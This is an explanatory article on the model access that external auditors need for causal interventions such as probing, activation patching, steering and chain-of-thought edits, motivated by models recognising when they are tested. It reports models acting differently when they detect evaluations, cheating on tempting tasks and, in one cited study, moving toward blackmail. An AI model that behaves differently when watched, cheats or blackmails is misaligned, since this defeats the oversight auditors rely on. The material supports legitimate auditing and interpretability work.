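# What model access external auditors need to run causal interventions

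## External auditors, model access and causal interventions

An external AI auditor is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model and reports on its safety. The developer decides what access the auditor gets, which can be a text box, the probabilities behind the text, the numbers inside the model while it runs, or the model itself. A text box is enough for some questions, such as whether a model can find a bug in a program, because the auditor can give it the program and check the answer. Finding out why a model behaves as it does is harder and generally requires a causal intervention, in which the auditor changes one part of the model or its input, holds the rest fixed and measures the effect on behaviour.

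Auditors now worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

### Why outputs cannot settle the question

Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a safety test. It might refuse them anywhere, or it might have recognised the test and would have complied with the same requests from an ordinary user. Both explanations predict the same transcript, so auditors can't tell which is correct by collecting more transcripts from the same test.

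Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested does not help an auditor much, because such remarks are rare. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The preceding model identified them less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). Asking the model afterwards does not help much either. Frontier models can sort transcripts into tests and real use well above chance, but, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, this leaves open whether the model recognised the test while it was answering.

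An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can still intervene by changing the prompt, with mixed results so far. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added one line to a task built to tempt models into cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days and covered a single task, very tentative. On OpenAI's research blog, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report that telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing did make a difference,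 and correct and incorrect statements moved success rates in opposite directions. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice also stated what the benchmark measured.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, which complicates the simple view that models behave better when they are being tested. An external auditor would need the developer's production records to repeat that comparison. Prompt experiments measure how a model responds to being told something, but do not show what it had already inferred from the unaltered test.

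*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would not have been reliable. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the auditing organisation Apollo Research, lists evaluation awareness among the main limitations of testing a model only in its final form, shortly before release.

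### What a model computes for one token

To examine more than a model's outputs, an auditor has to work with the intermediate computations that produce them. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might be split into "com", "put" and "ation".

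The model turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 of them. At each layer the model computes an update for each token position, using the vectors at that position and the earlier ones, and adds it to what was there. Writing h(ℓ, i) for the vector at layer ℓ and position i, and u(ℓ, i) for the update:

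h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ − 1, i) + u(ℓ, i)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer adds to it instead of replacing it, so information written early can remain readable many layers later, even if no later layer uses it. The residual stream vectors and the intermediate numbers inside each layer are the model's activations, which are specific to one run on one input.

From the last position's final vector the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

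pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature T sets how random the choice of token is. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer computes its update. They stay the same from one input to the next, so editing a weight changes every later run, while editing an activation changes only the current one. A gradient measures how much an output would change for a small change in a weight or an activation. In training, the developer computes the gradient of an error score with respect to the weights and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. An auditor can compute gradients without changing the weights, to find which parts of the model a given answer is most sensitive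 to.

### Observing a correlation, intervening on a cause

The obvious way to use activations is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the property of interest in them. Heidari and her co-authors built a simple probe for test recognition from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction in activation space, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. In all six open-weight models they studied, the score at the best layer separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But when another model graded the six models' written answers, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness.

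So the activations hold information that the text lacks, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains how a probe can still score well. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech, or, if it is flexible enough, it may fit noise. The property may also be present in the activations but have no effect on later layers.

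Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, give a clear example of information that a model encodes at an early layer but does not use there. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 research-planning conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. No character stated any credentials. A probe on the layer 8 activations just before the model's next turn identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. An auditor with only that figure might well conclude that the model takes its partner's expertise into account at layer 8.

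Okamoto and Sarti then used activation patching. They took pairs of conversations that differed only in one participant's expertise and, at a chosen layer, changed the activations of one conversation to match the other's. They measured how much of the difference reached the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At layer 8, where the probe was most accurate, the effect was only 0.01. It was 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40, although by then the probe's accuracy had fallen to near chance.

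This result comes from one model and a small synthetic corpus, and the main measure is itself a probe at the last layer, not a measure of behaviour. But a check on the model's output showed the same pattern. Late patches changed about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, had already found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded and what has a causal effect, in image models that count objects. They also warn that patching identifies which activations matter but not what information they carry. An auditor therefore needs probes as well.

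Heidari and colleagues also intervened on test recognition in four of their six models. They added the probe's direction to the activations while the models wrote, which is called steering. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the awareness score of the written answers by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction affects what these models write about being tested. Finding out whether it also makes them behave better would take a different measurement, such as counting refusals while steering towards "deployment". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment with this design. The researchers trained a model to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment reduced this behaviour. The researchers knew the right answer in advance because they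 had planted the behaviour, whereas an auditor of a commercial model does not know it.

### Boxes, and where writers draw their edges

Whether an auditor can run such an experiment depends on the access the developer grants, and the terms for describing that access are recent. Writing in 2023, when developers offered most of their leading models only through online interfaces, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research, interviewed researchers and sorted access into five styles. Sampling means sending prompts and receiving outputs, with logits if the provider shows them. Fine-tuning means training the model further. Inspecting means looking at weights, activations and gradients, and modifying means changing weights or activations. The last style, "meta", covers training data, training snapshots, families of related models and facts about how the developer built the model.

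They found that most safety evaluations at the time needed little beyond sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. Research into why models behave as they do often required both inspecting and modifying the model. Even so, the core features they recommended for a research interface included logits, fine-tuning and stable model versions, but not activations. They expected the case for access to model internals to grow stronger if interpretability methods matured.

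*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for levels of model access from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which is information about the model: documentation, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

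As far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had given auditors only black-box access and, at most, limited documentation. Casper and colleagues objected that such audits depend on which inputs the auditor tries and don't let auditors study a system's components separately. They also described "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. This access allows gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning, and in their table of audit techniques it differs from full white-box access only in the row for copying.

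Later papers kept the colour labels but drew the boundaries between them differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines grey-box access as some visibility beyond the standard interface, such as logits and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), and white-box access as full visibility of the weights and all internal components.

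| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | not placed | black-box | grey-box |
| Token probabilities or logits | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Observing some activations | grey-box | grey-box | not placed; all internals are white-box |
| Changing activations | white-box | white-box | not placed |
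| Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | white-box | grey-box | not placed |
| Training data | outside-the-box | a separate scale for information | white-box |

The three works share an author, Stephen Casper, but their differences matter to anyone negotiating an audit. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as visibility, so an auditor promised white-box access in those words could end up able to inspect all of the model but not change it. The white-box methods that Charnock and colleagues list do include changing activations, but not holding the weights.

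In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) had already called the existing taxonomies of access provisional. They also warned that describing access as a spectrum wrongly suggests that each increase in access brings a proportionate increase in usefulness.

### Five operations

It is safer to name what the auditor may do. Beyond sending text and seeing text or token probabilities, five operations cover the ground:

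- Read: see activations while the model processes an input. This is enough to train a probe.
- Write: change activations during a run, as in patching and steering, and see what the model does. The weights stay as they were.
- Differentiate: obtain gradients of a chosen output with respect to activations or weights.
- Train: update the weights, on the auditor's data and perhaps with the auditor's own error score, and test the altered model.
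- Copy: take the weights away and run the model on other machines.

An auditor with a copy of the model and the hardware to run it also has the other four kinds of access. A developer that doesn't provide a copy can grant those four in almost any combination. For example, commercial fine-tuning services, such as the one for GPT-4o that Charnock and colleagues mention, let customers train a model whose activations they cannot read.

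Gradient analysis falls between observation and intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations into features and ranked them by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answers were to them, as estimated by gradients. Many of the features the probe relied on were mainly readouts, with little sign of driving the answer. But a gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change. To find out what happens when a model's representation of being tested is removed entirely, the auditor has to remove it and run the model, which requires write access.

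## Which interventions need which operations on the model

An auditor with write access can intervene on just a few neurons. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the", set three neurons in one layer to 10 and let the run continue. The model completed the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". A neuron here is a single number in the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. The rest of the layer consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones.

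Most interventions overwrite or shift the output of some neurons or attention heads, or the residual stream. They differ mainly in where the new values come from, and this largely determines which operations the auditor needs.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. The auditor supplies a prompt and names the component. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt. Researchers usually measure how much this reduces the logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of a rival answer.

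Zero ablation needs only write access. The other two also need replacement values. The auditor can read these from earlier runs, or the host can compute and insert them without showing them to the auditor.

An auditor who can only switch components off may wrongly conclude that they hold specific knowledge. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small open model Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing had removed a constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no sign that this signal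 carried information about any particular capital.

### Activation patching

Activations carry several kinds of information at once, and ablation disturbs all of them. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", for example, its activations reflect the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching lets the researcher choose which of these to change. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language but not the landmark.

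The procedure set out by Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

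The measure is the logit difference LD between the two answers, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts it on a common scale:

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 4.0. At temperature 1 this makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome", since e⁴ ≈ 55. In the corrupted run the difference is −1.0, so "Rome" is 2.7 times as likely as "Paris". After the patch it is 2.5, and "Paris" is ahead again by a factor of 12. The patch restores

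(2.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 70%

of the effect. A share near 0 would mean that this activation, on its own, does little to bring the clean answer back. The shares of different components need not add up to 100%. A late component can restore almost everything because its clean activation already contains the work of the earlier components that feed it.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests can give different results. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring either one alone does not restore the behaviour, so denoising misses both and noising finds both. If either component is enough,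 denoising finds both, but noising misses them because corrupting one leaves the other working.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked attention heads by the results of intervening in each direction. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On another task, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. An auditor should therefore run both directions, which doubles the number of runs but needs no new permission.

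Patching needs write access and an interface that can carry activations from one run into another. The auditor needs to see only the two logits, not the activations. Path patching sends the new value to only one chosen later component, which can show whether one component affects the output directly or through another. This requires an interface that lets the auditor change what a single component receives.

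### Steering

To steer a model, the auditor adds a fixed vector v to an activation h, with a strength α:

h' = h + αv

*Steering Awareness* gives a typical recipe for the vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the model's activation on the request "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracts the average activation for 152 neutral words. The vector goes in about two-thirds of the way through the layers. A negative α pushes away from the concept. To remove whatever the activation holds along v, the auditor subtracts its projection:

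h' = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

After steering the model, the auditor measures its behaviour, such as the share of requests it refuses, or the probabilities it assigns to chosen words. The experiments on test recognition in the previous section worked this way. Steering with a vector that the developer supplies requires only write access to activations. To build a vector from their own examples, auditors also need read access, or a host that averages the activations for them.

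### Changing a learned feature

A vector built from a handful of prompts may mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions dᵢ out of a large dictionary, each with a strength fᵢ, plus a constant b:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by the texts on which it is active. Changing feature i from fᵢ to a new value gᵢ is then a form of steering:

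h' = h + (gᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

The push depends on how active the feature already was, so setting gᵢ to 0 removes the feature where it is present and does nothing elsewhere.

Changing a feature's strength with a finished dictionary of features requires write access and the feature's current strength, which the host can compute. Making the dictionary requires bulk read access to collect activations from a very large amount of text. Developers have already made such dictionaries for commercial models. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) mentions one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An auditor who uses the developer's dictionary avoids most of the work but can test only the features it contains.

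### Approximating a patch with gradients

Patching every neuron of a large model separately would take millions of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For an activation a, the estimated change in the logit difference is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂LD/∂a

with the gradient taken on the corrupted run. As *Conversations* (2025) describes it, a single backward pass gives the gradients for every activation. Together with the stored activations from the clean and corrupted runs, that covers the whole model. The auditor needs to read and differentiate but changes nothing.

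The estimate treats the rest of the model as linear between the two activation values, so it is best for screening. In a second experiment, Yavuz used it to rank all the neurons in the relevant layers, measured the real effect of the top 300 one at a time, and then chose 12 to study. Measuring the real effects requires write access.

### Trained interchange interventions

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether the model works like a simple program they have written down, rather than whether a component matters, as with the methods so far. For example, a sentence beginning "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are". A program for this would store one variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, and use it to choose the verb. If the model stores such a variable somewhere, copying just that variable from a sentence about one key should change "are" to "is" and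 leave everything else unchanged.

The variable may not line up with any neuron, so the researcher has to search for it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, set out the standard method, distributed alignment search. A matrix W rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and a matrix D of zeros and ones picks out the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable. With I as the identity matrix, the intervention is

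h' = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_target + D W h_source]

Gradient descent adjusts W until replacing h_target with h' makes the model give the answers the program predicts. The score is the share of correct predictions on new pairs of inputs.

The auditor has to read activations, write them and compute gradients, since the error signal must travel from the output back through the later layers. The model's own weights stay frozen, but an access agreement that simply forbids "training" could rule this method out by accident.

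The score is not very informative unless W is linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any model to any program. It also reports scores above 80% on untrained models with random weights.

### Weight edits

To run an intervention on weights, the auditor sets some of them to zero or to other values and compares the edited model's behaviour with the original's on the same prompts. Some weight edits are equivalent to activation edits. A neuron adds its activation, times a fixed vector of output weights, to the residual stream, so setting those weights to zero has exactly the same effect as setting the activation to zero at every position of every run. An auditor with only write access to the weights can therefore reproduce this activation edit.

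Other edits have no such equivalent. *Weight Patching* (2026) transfers weights, one component at a time, between a base model and a version specialised for some behaviour, to find where the specialisation is stored. Patching activations between the same two models instead shows where in the computation the information starts to have an effect. A component found this way may only be passing on what an edited earlier one produced.

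Weight edits need the train operation in an unusually strong form, since the auditor has to set particular weights. A commercial fine-tuning service changes the weights but leaves the training procedure to decide which ones and by how much. (Fine-tuning as an audit method in its own right comes later, with access to the weights.)

### Controls and what they cost

When adding a steering vector changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be the vector's length rather than its direction. The basic control is therefore a random vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares 109 steering settings with this control and two stricter ones: vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors matched for how much they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts. The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three controls had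 effects near zero.

A random vector can be too weak a control for a steering experiment. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for a particular task had an effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while four comparison vectors of equal size scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.544 and a random vector 0.175, but three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. An auditor who had tested only the random vector would have wrongly reported that the effect was specific to the task vector.

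*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a reversal test. A vector for Paris should raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the vector for Tokyo should do the opposite, and random vectors should do neither. For ablation and patching, the corresponding control is to insert values from unrelated prompts. Yavuz used this control to identify neurons that only seemed to encode capitals.

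These controls need an interface that accepts any vector the auditor sends, not just ones the developer has approved. The auditor must read activations to build new vectors from shuffled labels, and needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, with and without steering, to match the disturbance on unrelated prompts. The controls also require more runs. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 sampled directions for each control.

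One strength is also not enough. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place interventions on a component on a single scale. If the component's activation is a on one prompt and a' on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a')/2 − (λ/2)(a' − a)

so that λ = 1 leaves it alone, λ = 0 puts it halfway and λ = −1 swaps it completely. Zero ablation lands wherever 0 happens to fall on this scale, so the same operation can be a mild change on one prompt and an extreme one on the next. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses of later components at three doses, then ran two doses in between. The lines predicted the new results fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Past λ = −1 the response levelled off.

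Steering also has a usable range of strengths. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a Llama model steered to seek a closer or more distant relationship with its users. Each unit of strength added 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, but the text degraded more at ±1.5, so the trials with people used only strengths between −1 and 1. To test different strengths, an auditor needs a continuous setting instead of an on/off switch, and some view of the activations' normal range.

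Testing on held-out prompts checks whether a vector, layer or strength works beyond the examples used to choose it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that steering often fails to carry over to slightly reworded prompts, and that on some prompts it shifts the output in the wrong direction. This test requires no further operation on the model, but auditors need more runs and the freedom to use prompts the developer has not seen.

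Checking for general damage requires more access. If a steered model refuses fewer harmful requests, it may have stopped treating the situation as a test, or it may have become worse at everything, including recognising harmful requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tracks eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma models and finds that they generally grow as steering becomes more effective. No method of steering activations had a better overall trade-off than prompting the model. That result matters more to someone building a product than to an auditor, who steers to learn what an internal representation does. But the auditor still has to run ordinary benchmarks with the intervention switched on. This requires write access throughout long answers to perhaps thousands of prompts, which an interface built to patch a single token can't provide.

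### Activations outside the normal range

A patched activation may be one that the model would never produce by itself. In a simple example from Grant and colleagues, a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They also found that interventions with average-difference vectors, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

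Adding the average difference between two classes to a model's activations can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In a small network that Grant and colleagues worked through by hand, one unit stayed at zero on every natural input. The intervention switched that unit on, and the network gave exactly the answer the experimenter expected. Anyone looking only at the output would have credited the normal mechanism.

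Grant and colleagues do not conclude that such interventions are worthless. A shift that has no effect on the later layers is harmless, and whether a shift matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that some vector is enough to control the behaviour, an intervention that produces that behaviour through an unusual mechanism may be acceptable.

In an ordinary model, no one knows which interventions succeeded through an unusual pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts, and could be switched off to see which interventions had relied on them.

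On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far the patched activation lay from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing every later neuron back into the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, then checking whether the answer stayed the same. This identified false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

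Trained interventions were the most vulnerable. On the same task, when the planted pathways were detectable, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successful interventions worked through them. Gradient descent optimizes for the right answer regardless of which pathway produces it, and the planted pathways were easier to exploit than the model's own.

The problem was rarer in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions. About 30% of that version's successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. A clean result from this check rules out only one kind of error, because the check had caught no more than 2.6% of false successes when the planted pathways kept every neuron in range.

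For now, a plain patch between two natural prompts is safer evidence than a trained intervention with a higher score. The downstream check requires auditors to read and write neurons in the later layers, so permission to change one agreed layer is not enough.

### Backup components

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, but the margin between the names fell by only 0.28 from 2.57 because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

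Gong and colleagues find backup heads by ablating twice. They measure each remaining head's effect with the main heads in place and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the effect grew. This found the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for a gradient method, the best of those that use only the intact model. They also prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone, so an auditor can tell them apart only by removing the main heads. The method needs no gradients, but the auditor must be able to change several components in one run.

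Researchers still disagree about what backups do before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most are active all along, rather than switched on by the ablation. In four models, they found that many later components constantly counteract the main signal, in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal therefore weakens the opposition, which looks like repair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that heads labeled "backup" don't all behave the same way. Of the four backup heads in GPT-2 small that most resemble the main ones, three had about the same effect with or without the main heads.

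Measurements in the larger GPT-2 XL suggest that both accounts are partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separately measures how much of the recovery comes from weaker opposition from heads and how much comes from larger contributions by other components. With ten heads ablated, the model recovered 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from other components.

An auditor does not need to settle this dispute. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that compensation is usually partial, about 70% in one well-known case, so the original effect usually remains visible. But the effect can be faint, as in the GPT-2 example, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

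### More than one explanation

Even a well-controlled patch doesn't show that the auditor has found the only mechanism. Yavuz asked three small models questions with a hidden intermediate step. In one question, the intermediate step is "Simba", the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is "Scar", the villain. Patching 12 selected neurons with their values from a question about the hero made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For 17 of the 28 questions where patching the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it alone.

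This is a general problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments in which several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly. (A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour.)

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choice of settings in a circuit search could affect an audit. Mahale searched for the circuit behind the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second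 most common placed it in the late layers. Using a single evaluation metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. It was still 27% when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and checked only whether the behaviour was in the early, middle or late layers.

The result comes from one task in one small, old model, and Mahale makes no claim about larger ones. The circuits were also more consistent than random circuits of the same size. But the result should worry anyone who wants to put a circuit diagram in an audit report.

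An auditor can show that a model's representation of being tested affects its refusals with a single intervention that changes the refusals and passes the controls, even if five others would have done the same. But the existence of other interventions that work equally well undermines the claim that a given circuit is the only cause of a behaviour, or that removing the circuit has removed the behaviour. Auditors who need to make such claims should fix their settings in advance, repeat the analysis under other reasonable settings and report how often the conclusion changes. They can do this only if they control the settings themselves, so having the developer run a single experiment for them is not enough.

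### Interventions and operations

The labels "grey-box" and "white-box" don't reliably show what each method needs. Tlaie and Farrell list steering vectors and path patching among grey-box techniques, while Charnock and colleagues class any change to activations as white-box. The table therefore lists the operations each intervention needs. "Host only" means the host has to record or compute activations but the auditor need not see them. None of these interventions requires the auditor to take away a copy of the weights.

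| Intervention | Read | Write | Differentiate | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | no | yes | no | no |
| Mean or resample ablation | host only | yes | no | no |
| Activation patching, path patching | host only | yes | no | no |
| Steering with a supplied vector | no | yes | no | no |
| Steering with the auditor's own vector | yes, or host computes averages | yes | no | no |
| Changing a feature from a supplied dictionary | host only | yes | no | no |
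| Changing a feature from the auditor's own dictionary | yes, in bulk | yes | no | no |
| Attribution patching | yes | no; yes to confirm the estimates | yes | no |
| Trained interchange intervention | yes | yes | yes | no; the model's weights stay frozen |
| Weight edit | no | no | no | yes, with control over individual weights |

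## What auditors can test through text and token probabilities

An auditor without access to a model's activations can still change the prompt and, if the interface allows it, the reasoning the model has written so far.

### Changing one fact in a prompt

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, asked Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email to potential investors. The company's documents included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. To find out why, the researchers changed one thing at a time. The rate fell to 35% when the product tracked vehicles instead of people, and to 51% when they deleted a sentence about the workflow being automated. It was 88% when the email was addressed to the company's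 board and 11% when it was addressed to the landlords.

When Kimi had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethical concerns 84% of the time. But telling it that investors faced no risk had only about a third of the effect of removing the ethical problem, lowering the disclosure rate to 54%.

Changing facts one at a time can miss a real cause, just as ablating one component can have little effect when another compensates for it. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden at first lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. It is also hard to change only one fact. Sweden differs from Myanmar in laws, politics and much else, so the auditor has to check how the edit changed the model's interpretation of the situation. Aditya and Gerson did this for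 the vehicle version by re-examining Kimi's justifications, and found that ethical ones had dropped from 84% to 26%.

Auditors can apply the same method to evaluation awareness by using matched prompts that differ only in whether they mention a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies a betting task in which models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in most of the models tested. The paper takes this as evidence that hidden test awareness was not causing the bias, since a model that already knew about the test should not have reacted to the note. This inference is reasonable but assumes that the note has no effect on a model that merely suspects a test.

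All these experiments measure the effect of an input. As *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out, editing the input tests whether a model is sensitive to some information, but not where or how the model uses it. The disclosure rates are consistent with Kimi having a general representation of harm to people, but also with it responding to particular words in the legal review.

### Editing the model's reasoning

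Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer or act, and an auditor can intervene there too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this procedure:

1. Collect the model's reasoning on a question and split it into steps.
2. Alter one step and delete everything after it.
3. Make the model continue from the altered step.
4. Compare the new answer with the original one.

An auditor can alter a step in a model's chain of thought and have the model continue from there. If the model still reaches its original answer, that step did not determine it. The model has to continue the same chain of thought, because if it received the altered reasoning in a new message, it could work out the answer again from the question.

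Handwritten edits can give misleading results. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or took from other transcripts had effects near zero. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An auditor who inserts one handwritten sentence and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the idea it expresses has no effect.

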